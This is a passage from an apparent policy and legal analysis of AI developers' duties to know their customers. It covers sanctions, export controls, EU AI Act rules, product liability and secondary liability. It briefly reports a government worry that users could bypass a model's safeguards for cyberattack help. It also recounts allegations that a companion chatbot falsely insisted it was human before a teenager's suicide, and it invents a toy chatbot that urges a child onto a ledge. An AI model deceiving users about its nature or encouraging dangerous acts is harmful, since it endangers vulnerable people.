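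The reseller rules, the part of the proposal that most resembles KYCC, have a weaker legal basis than the duty to verify direct foreign customers. That duty comes from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The order relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which the president has extended to April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers, like the requirement to report AI training, comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the main authority for the reseller rules. Commerce might still be able to justify some reseller checks under the 2021 order, because it mentions sub-lessees.

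### Sanctions apply even to unknown customers

US sanctions prohibit companies from providing services, directly or indirectly, to listed people and to certain places. The Treasury can impose a civil penalty even if the company did not know whom it was serving. OpenAI's contract makes each customer responsible for its own compliance with sanctions, but it does not bind the Treasury.

In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay the US Treasury's sanctions office almost $3 million over 1,339 apparent violations, after its software and services reached sanctioned people and users in places such as Crimea, Iran and Cuba. Microsoft had sold many of the licences through intermediaries and often lacked complete or accurate information about the final customer. No general rule required it to identify its resellers' customers, but it was still liable when some of them turned out to be under sanctions.

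A provider that sells only to American companies is in much the same position if those companies have users abroad. The sensible response is to screen direct customers, block sanctioned regions, and require intermediaries to do the same. This reduces the risk without the provider having to hold every user's name.

### Export controls and the question of who is using the model

Export controls may depend on the recipient, the place or the intended use. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that American cloud services used to train or run AI models for companies headquartered in China might need a licence. According to the risk-data company Kharon, this applied if the seller knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately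 avoids the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by refusing to read a customer's website.

It is much less clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might control:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, but they stay on the provider's servers when a customer uses an API.
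- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use certain items.
- **Any use of the model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend them to remote access to controlled technology.

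TNW's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI and Google sell access to their models to blacklisted Chinese companies through Singapore. A rule against exporting to those companies would not necessarily stop these sales if remote use is not an export.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. By Anthropic's account, the order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered the company's own foreign employees. Officials worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that a tester had found only a narrow weakness, which exposed minor flaws that the government already knew about.

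Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. It said that blocking only foreign users was not technically feasible at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Two weeks later, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners". Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days after the order (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

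The order did not require Anthropic to identify anyone, but to keep the models available to Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know which users were American. Ordinary customer checks would not have been enough, because an American company may employ an Indian engineer, and someone with an internet address in Ohio may not be a citizen. The maker of the tutoring app has probably never asked the student for a passport. Even if every company in the chain had shared all its customer records, Anthropic would still not have known most users' citizenship.

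The order's value as legal precedent is doubtful. The government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) examined it, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the use of export law as unprecedented. The order also applied to only one company, for less than three weeks. Still, it gives providers a commercial reason to know more about their users, because a company that can separate permitted users from forbidden ones may avoid closing a product worldwide.

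A separate rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, put some model weights under export control. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it in 2025 and said it would formally rescind it later. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded the rule, but the law firm Pillsbury says it remained legally in effect after a decision by a congressional watchdog in May 2026. Either way, a control on weights does little to identify people who use a model through an API.

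### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, is the bill that deals most directly with relays. It would punish relays but would not require providers to check their customers. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it on 5 August, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee.

The bill defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign person who knowingly supplies an account that lets a customer bypass a model owner's location restrictions. The customer must be a "person of concern", which includes anyone in China or Russia. A relay selling access to Claude to students in Beijing would fit the definition even if none of them copied the model. The bill exempts services that only disguise a user's location to give people internet access for free expression.

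The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify such sellers and the people extracting capabilities from American models. The president would then have to freeze any property under American control belonging to those who were persons of concern. Companies that had extracted capabilities, or helped others do so through account networks, would also go on an export blacklist. The bill treats Hong Kong as part of China, but an independent reseller in Singapore might escape these penalties unless it took part in extraction itself.

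The bill would let model owners share information with Commerce through a confidential channel, but it would not require them to do so, to verify customers, or to ask intermediaries for names. It would still make weak checks riskier, because a provider could find that one of its customers was a sanctioned relay using thousands of false names.

Other bills concentrate on the developers themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would set up a federal register in which the largest developers disclose who owns them, and it would require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Another House bill, which a Republican member introduced in June 2026, would require developers of advanced systems to report serious failures and security breaches, according to PYMNTS (2026). California, New York and Illinois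 have already enacted laws that include incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A developer could comply with rules of this kind while knowing very little about who uses its models. (The Atlantic Council has proposed ownership disclosure all the way down the chain of AI resellers and business customers.)

### What the EU's AI Act sends down the chain

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on supply chains, but they mostly require providers to inform the companies that build on their models. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to any company that intends to put the model into its own AI system. The Act calls such a company a "downstream provider". If the Ohio company sold its chatbot in Europe, it would be a downstream provider, and a clinic using the chatbot would be a "deployer" in the Act's narrower sense.

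The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for the downstream provider to meet its own legal duties. An annex sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the technical requirements for integrating it, and information about its training data. Article 53 does not require the downstream provider to describe its product or users in return. The model's provider could publish much of this on a website without knowing who reads it.

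The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Providers that sign its transparency chapter promise to publish contact details and normally to answer downstream companies' requests for more information within 14 days. A provider learns something about the companies that ask, but careless companies are perhaps the least likely to do so. Signatories also record how they distribute a model, such as through an API or a software suite, but they don't have to list the customers who receive it.

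Article 25 comes closer to requiring the two sides to exchange information. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications, and most of the Act's rules for those systems do not apply yet. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes legally responsible as its provider. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

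The same article requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and help the suppliers will give. To sign such an agreement, a model's provider would presumably have to learn who the maker is and roughly what it is building. This information would be useful, but it would be a by-product of a duty to help the maker, and it would not cover the employers who buy the recruitment software or the applicants it assesses.

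When an organisation using a high-risk system discovers a serious incident, Article 26 requires it to inform the system's provider immediately, and then others, including the authorities. An employer would therefore alert the company that made its recruitment software. The article does not require that company to pass the report on to the developer of the underlying model.

### Reporting incidents that someone else sees first

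Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. These providers must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The code of practice gives signatories between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. For a death, the limit is ten days after the provider learns that its model was involved. If a patient dies after following the medicines chatbot's advice, the news may reach the chatbot's maker but not the model's provider, which would then have no report to make.

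To reduce this problem, the code's signatories agree to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media, and to tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents to them. The code also lists restricting API access to vetted users as a possible safety measure. This would be a form of KYC, but the code allows providers to reduce the risk in other ways and does not require them to check each customer's customers.

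### How EU marketplaces verify their traders

The EU already requires customer checks from another kind of online business. Article 30 of its Digital Services Act applies to marketplaces where consumers buy from outside traders, with an exemption for small ones. Before a trader can offer anything to people in the EU, the marketplace must obtain:

- its name, address, telephone number and email address
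- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic equivalent
- its payment account details
- its entry in a trade register, if it has one
- a promise to offer only products and services that comply with EU law

The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that these details are reliable and complete. It can use free official databases or ask for supporting documents, but the Act does not expect costly investigations. If the marketplace has reason to think something is wrong, it must ask the trader to correct the problem and suspend any trader that does not. The marketplace deletes the information six months after its contract with the trader ends. In June 2025, the European Commission made commitments by AliExpress legally binding, including commitments on tracing traders.

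Article 30 requires checks only on the trader. If a shop in Hamburg sold Alilo's rabbit on Amazon's German site, Amazon would have to verify the shop. It would not have to find out which wholesaler supplied the rabbit or whose model generates its replies to the child, and OpenAI would learn nothing from the check.

Verifying one tier is enough for a marketplace because it deals with both the trader and the shopper. It has verified the trader, and it has the shopper's account or at least a delivery address. An AI provider that verified the Ohio company just as carefully would still not know who the clinics and their patients were.

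## When is a developer liable for a defective product built by someone else?

Suppose a patient at one of those clinics takes a dangerous dose because the Ohio company's chatbot recommended it. The patient can sue the Ohio company, but a small company may be unable to pay, so the patient's lawyer will probably consider suing OpenAI too. American courts generally hold the supplier of a part liable only if the part was defective, or if the supplier helped build it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. A developer that only sells access to a sound model should therefore be fairly safe from liability. But courts have barely begun to apply the rule to AI, and the leading case, against Google, settled before a court could rule on the facts.

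### Negligence and product liability

A negligence claim concerns the defendant's behaviour. The patient must show that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused the injury. If the company never tested its chatbot on common medicines, that would be good evidence of carelessness.

In most American states, a seller can be strictly liable for a defective product, meaning it must pay for the harm even if it was careful. The defect may be a manufacturing error in one item, a dangerous design or a missing warning. The patient might argue that the chatbot was defectively designed because it never compared its doses with a standard reference. In design cases, strict liability and negligence overlap because courts often consider whether the company could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

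Strict liability applies only to products, which makes it harder to use against software companies. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that American law treated software as a service for decades and handled most disputes under the contract between seller and user. Courts have also generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book usually can't claim that the book was defective. A chatbot's makers can raise both objections because it is software that produces words.

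### The rule for suppliers of parts

In 1996, a worker named McArthur Davis reached into a metal press at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis to remove a piece of scrap. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. Komatsu had supplied the press with an infrared beam that shut the line down if anything crossed it. But another company, Orii, had drawn up a layout that put a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the beam switched off.

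Davis settled with Orii and also sued Komatsu. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court then asked Tennessee's highest court to explain the state's law on suppliers of parts. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) adopted section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A restatement is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and it has legal force only where courts adopt it. Under section 5, the supplier of a part is liable for harm from the finished product if:

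- the part is itself defective and that defect causes the harm, or
- the supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

According to the Tennessee ruling, every court that had faced the issue had adopted some version of this doctrine. California's supreme court gave the same two conditions in a passage quoted in the state's model jury instructions (Justia, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*).

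Courts adopted the rule mainly because they did not want suppliers to have to inspect their customers' products, a concern that applies directly to KYCC. One court objected that a supplier would have to "retain an expert in every finished product manufacturer's line of business". OpenAI has 2 million business customers in fields from dentistry to toys, so it could make the same objection with more force.

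Knowing a customer's plans does not make a supplier liable either. In an older case that the Tennessee Supreme Court discusses, a company sold a furnace to a foundry, knowing how the foundry meant to install it. The foundry left an open pit around the furnace, and a worker fell in. The furnace company was not liable, because the furnace worked properly and the foundry had designed the pit.

According to the official commentary on section 5, a supplier can substantially participate by designing a part specially for the product, helping alter the product so that it accepts the part, or playing a large role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications does not count, and neither does technical advice on its own. Learning from a sign-up question what a customer is building should not make a developer liable under section 5. The risk is greater if the developer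 then redesigns the product with the customer.

### The claims against Google

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. According to the complaint, Sewell had become addicted to the app and attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia blamed design choices such as the lack of age checks and the use of characters that behaved like people and often insisted they were.

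The complaint connected Google to the app in several ways. Character's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed the language model LaMDA at Google. Google declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two began work on their start-up before they left. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Google later supplied the cloud computing and specialised chips the app needed. In August 2024, Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license Character's technology and rehired both founders.

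Google moved to dismiss the case, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Google could be liable if Garcia's account was right. The case had not gone to trial, and the order contains no finding that Google supplied any part of the app.

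**Google as the maker of a part.** Conway wrote that Character's use of technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway accepted that these allegations, if true, could amount to substantial participation. Garcia alleged that the model was defective because its human-like manner led Sewell to read too much into its words.

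The reasoning about chips is the weakest part of the ruling. Conway cited an earlier case in which the court found no substantial participation by a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker. Renting out computing power seems to involve less participation in a product's design than designing the seats did. It also resembles the technical services that the commentary on section 5 says are not enough on their own. Google's alleged role in creating the model is a better basis for the claim, but Garcia would have had to prove it.

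**Google as a helper.** Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of another company's wrong and substantial assistance in committing it. Missing the warning signs is not enough. Garcia relied on internal research in which Google employees had raised concerns about the dangers of LaMDA, and on cloud services that Google had fitted to Character's needs. Conway found that these allegations could support the claim. (Liability for customers who deliberately misuse a model raises further questions about knowledge.)

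Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the missing age check, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A claim that the medicines chatbot lacked a dose check would fit this description better than a claim that one of its answers was wrong. Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this distinction fails, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

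For the negligence claim, Conway applied a Florida rule that a company owes a duty if it creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control that risk. This test may be harder on an API provider than section 5. A provider that knows a customer is building a medicines chatbot can foresee that the chatbot might recommend a wrong dose, and can close the customer's account. The more a provider learns about its customers' products, the harder it may be to deny that it could have acted.

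### How the case ended

Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesman called Google and Character.AI "entirely separate" and denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, told Law360 it was "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying the app's digital infrastructure (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

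In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling early. In January 2026, Google and Character agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms were secret and the court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

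Garcia alleged a much closer relationship between the two companies than an ordinary API customer has with its provider, so the ruling doesn't expose everyone who supplies a language model for someone else's product to strict liability, as Goldman feared it might. Goldman also pointed out that evidence could have changed the result. Google might have shown, for example, that either company had fixed the problems its employees identified in LaMDA. The case settled, so no court will weigh that evidence, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

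Later lawsuits have mostly concerned developers' own chatbots. A California court has grouped cases against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes a suit by the family of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and another by Florida's attorney general. OpenAI sold the finished product itself in all of these cases, so the rule on parts does not apply. No court appears to have decided whether a company that only supplies a model through an API is liable as the maker of a part.

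These cases could still settle whether section 5 applies to models. In May 2026, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, an API model would probably not be a product either, and injured people would have to rely mainly on negligence.

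### Three invented cases

The following cases assume that an American court treats the model as a product and applies section 5.

**Ordinary API access.** The Ohio company opens an account and builds its chatbot without help. The provider warns in its documentation that the model sometimes gets doses wrong and tells customers to check every dose against an approved reference. The company skips the check, and the chatbot recommends ten times the right dose.

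The company is probably liable and the provider probably is not, because the provider disclosed the weakness, the company could have dealt with it, and the provider had no part in designing the chatbot. The patient's best argument would be that a model that outputs wrong doses in confident language is itself defective. Courts have not settled what counts as a defect in a general-purpose model, so the error rate would matter. The provider would be more likely to be liable if the model was wrong far more often than the documentation suggested, or if a reasonable check would have missed the error.

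A developer's engineers spend four months working with a toymaker on a talking rabbit for five-year-olds. They retrain the model to sound playful and remove a safety filter because it slows the replies. The rabbit encourages a child to climb onto a window ledge, and the child falls.

The developer could be liable even if the original model would have refused to give that encouragement, because its engineers helped create the defect. The emails and design records would be crucial because they would show who decided to remove the filter. Tests could show whether the filter would have blocked the rabbit's reply. The developer would have a good defence if its engineers had only given technical advice by answering questions about the API, or if the toymaker had removed the filter after they left.

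A developer's tests show that its model misplaces the decimal point in one of every 200 doses it calculates from a patient's weight. The developer releases the model without telling anyone about the error. A company uses the model for 10,000 of these calculations a month and gets about 50 wrong doses, one of which injures a patient.

Here the model was faulty before any customer used it, so it doesn't matter that the developer had no role in the finished product. Fischer (2002) mentions a comparable example from an earlier restatement, which suggests that a supplier of arsenic-contaminated coffee beans would be liable for the poisoning. The patient must prove that this fault, not a mistake by the company, caused the wrong dose. Strict liability does not depend on the developer's knowledge, but the test results would make negligence much easier to prove and might justify punitive damages.

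Liability is less clear if the developer warned the company and the company ignored the warning. Fischer found that cases on when parts suppliers must warn people often appear contradictory. In a lawsuit over deaths linked to a generator, later appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the trial judge found that the engine's maker had no duty to warn the generator's users. In California, a supplier can sometimes meet its duty by warning the buyer, if it reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. A developer that knows nothing about its customer would find it hard to show that its reliance was reasonable.

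### The European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive. EU countries must write the new rules into their own laws.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. OpenAI's main argument in Florida would therefore be much weaker in Europe. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It also doesn't treat pure information, such as the text of an e-book, as a product, so European courts may still disagree about whether a chatbot's words count as part of the software or as information.

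If the Ohio company sold its chatbot in Germany, the company would be the manufacturer of the finished product and the model would probably be a component. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. An injured patient could claim the full amount from either. If a court awarded €500,000 and the Ohio company had gone bankrupt, the model's developer would owe all of it.

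The developer would have several possible defences:

- The product's defect came from the finished product's design, or from instructions that its manufacturer gave to the component's maker.
- The defect probably did not exist when the component went on the market. This defence fails if the defect came from an update, or from a missing safety update, that was under the developer's control.
- Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence.

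In the first hypothetical case, the provider would argue that the chatbot's design was at fault because the company left out the dose check. That argument would fail in the case of the known fault. The talking rabbit is harder to classify because the original model was sound, but a court might treat the developer as one of the toy's manufacturers.

| Question | Section 5 in the United States | EU directive |
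|---|---|---|
| Is the model a product? | Unsettled | Probably, as software |
| Is the developer liable if the model itself is defective? | Yes, if the defect causes the harm | Yes, if it makes the finished product defective and causes the harm |
| Is the developer liable if only the integration is defective? | Only if it substantially participated | Not as a component maker, but perhaps as a manufacturer of the product |

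The directive also makes claims easier for injured people to prove, which matters when few outsiders understand the system. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, such as its test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

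Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. A distributor can become liable if it fails to name its own supplier, or a responsible company in the EU, within a month of being asked. That gives companies a reason to keep track of their suppliers, rather than their customers' customers as KYCC would.

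A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission put forward in September 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend mostly on each country's law.

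### What contracts can change

OpenAI's terms make a customer responsible for what its end users do, but the patient never agreed to them. A contract generally binds only the parties who accept it, so OpenAI cannot use its agreement with the Ohio company to defeat the patient's claim. The patient may have accepted the chatbot's own terms of use, which might limit claims against the Ohio company or require arbitration. Those terms might also protect OpenAI, depending on their wording and on state law. In the EU, a company cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person under the new directive.

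Contracts work much better for allocating the final cost between companies. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay the patient $3 million, and the Ohio company has promised to indemnify the developer. The developer pays the patient, then bills the Ohio company. If that company has only $400,000 in assets and insurance, the developer loses the other $2.6 million.

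In *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, a January 2026 commentary for Bloomberg Government, the lawyer Lena Kempe advised AI companies to reconsider their indemnity clauses after the *Garcia* ruling. She suggested that companies could forbid high-risk uses such as mental health, and could require customers to report uses outside the original agreement and to indemnify the company against lawsuits arising from their changes to the model. She also recommended monitoring how customers use the technology.

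Indemnities give a developer a reason to check its direct customers that section 5 does not provide. The developer needs to know whether a customer could pay an indemnity claim, whether it has insurance, and whether its product could cause expensive injuries. It can find this out without identifying any patients.

### The AI LEAD Act and state laws

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over harmful AI products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product.

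A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek repayment from the developer. If the developer was in court and able to pay, and the deployer had neither substantially modified nor deliberately misused the system, the court would dismiss the deployer from the case.

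The bill would therefore shift liability towards the model's developer. But it defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. That probably includes the Ohio company, which designed the chatbot. A court might treat the company as the developer of the chatbot and OpenAI as the developer of the model, and would then have to decide whose product caused the harm.

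The bill would also override contract terms between developers and deployers that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI. It might override some of the protections in providers' current terms, although the summary doesn't say that it would override ordinary indemnities.

The AI LEAD Act is not law. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, cosponsored it in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* still lists the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the latest action. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley promoted further legislation, which would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. This put him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that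 would make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Product liability and negligence are mainly matters of state law, so an injured person can already sue without a new federal law. Some states have added rules for AI. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so OpenAI could blame the Ohio company. Another California law lets people sue companion chatbot operators who break its safety rules. It defines an operator as the company that makes the chatbot available to users, which would usually be the deployer.

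In September 2026, the Florida attorney general's office proposed heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The state has not enacted the proposal.

Congress could still displace some of these state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of that month and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

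## Does knowing about downstream misuse make a developer liable for it?

Product liability deals with defective products. But a customer can also use a model that works as its developer intended to cheat or injure people, and the victims may then sue the developer for helping. In the United States, a company is generally not liable just because it knows that some customers misuse its service. The risk of liability is greater if the company knows that a particular customer is misusing the service and keeps serving them, but how much greater depends on the kind of claim.

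### Knowing, wanting and helping

Secondary liability is liability for helping or encouraging someone else to commit a wrong. Courts consider what the defendant knew, what it intended and how much it helped, and any of these can be present without the others. A taxi driver who unwittingly takes a burglar to a house helps without knowing. A neighbour who overhears the plan knows but doesn't help. Someone who hates the householder may want the burglary to succeed but do nothing to help. None of them would normally be liable, but a friend who knew the plan, supported it and drove the car would be.

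An AI provider usually starts out like the taxi driver. If one of a coding assistant's 10,000 subscribers uses it to write malicious software, the model helps, but the provider may not know and presumably doesn't want the software to work. The hard cases arise when the provider learns about the misuse and keeps serving the subscriber.

### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of customers. A monitoring company notified it of more than 160,000 instances of suspected piracy linked to subscribers' internet addresses, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but Sony and other music companies sued in 2018, saying it had kept serving known repeat offenders. A jury awarded them $1 billion, or roughly $100,000 for each of some 10,000 songs.

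A federal appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe copyright. In its view, supplying internet access to a customer while knowing that the customer would use it to infringe was culpable enough.

On 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of the nine justices that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.21 Secondary Liability* quotes his statement that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe" is insufficient. A copyright owner can prove intent in only two ways.

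The first is to show that the provider induced the infringement, which requires specific acts of encouragement. The court's earlier example was Grokster, which marketed its file-sharing software to former users of Napster, a service known for pirated music. The second is to show that the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use. Sony itself won on this point in 1984, when film companies sued over its Betamax video recorder, because people could also use it to record programmes and watch them later. Thomas found that Cox had not encouraged piracy and that internet access has many lawful uses.

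Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law too far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), she would have kept open other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. Cox would not have been liable on that ground either, because the notices identified an internet connection and not the person using it. Many people in a household or university can share one connection, so Cox didn't know whom it was helping.

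End-user codes would give an AI provider much of that missing knowledge, because they link suspicious requests to a single subscriber. In a copyright case, the extra knowledge alone would not make the provider liable under Thomas's rule, but it could strengthen the case against the provider under Sotomayor's approach.

*Cox* is a copyright decision and doesn't settle claims about fraud, injury or terrorism. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) argues that the decision also applies to patents, because the court relied on the similarity between copyright and patent law. The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to sue AI companies when their users produce infringing material.

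The ruling leaves AI companies exposed to two other copyright claims. A court might decide that the company itself made the infringing copy, which would make it directly liable. A copyright owner might also claim vicarious liability, which requires no knowledge of the infringement. It applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to stop. The appeals court cleared Cox of this because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. API providers usually charge by the amount of text, so they earn money on every infringing answer, though they could reply that they charge the same for lawful ones.

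### Terrorists on Twitter, guns in Mexico

The leading modern case on aiding and abetting is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a U.S. law that lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to stop it.

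The justices assumed these allegations were true and still rejected the claim unanimously. They accepted that the companies knew they were playing some part in ISIS's activities, but Thomas wrote that the companies had, at most, "stood back and watched". The family had not alleged that the gunman used the platforms, that ISIS used them to plan the attack, or that the companies treated ISIS differently from billions of other users.

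Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. In an older case that the justices discussed, Linda Hamilton helped her partner, a burglar named Welch, turn stolen goods into money. She was not present when Welch killed a householder during a burglary. The court still held her liable for the death because her help was deliberate and regular enough to support every burglary, and a killing was a foreseeable result of one.

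The family also failed to identify any legal duty for a provider to cut off customers it discovers are using its service for illegal ends. Thomas left room for such a duty in other situations. He wrote that a supplier might also be liable, for example, if it provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous to a terrorist group. He cited a drug distributor that had mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation.

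An AI provider could rely on much of this reasoning, since it offers the same API to everyone and most people use it lawfully. However, the platforms in *Taamneh* only carried and sorted messages that ISIS had written, whereas a model can write a fraudulent letter or malicious code itself, which is more direct help. The exception for dangerous goods might also apply to a model with unusual hacking abilities, especially if its developer had restricted access because of them. Jackson stressed in a separate opinion that the decision was narrow and that different facts might lead to a different outcome.

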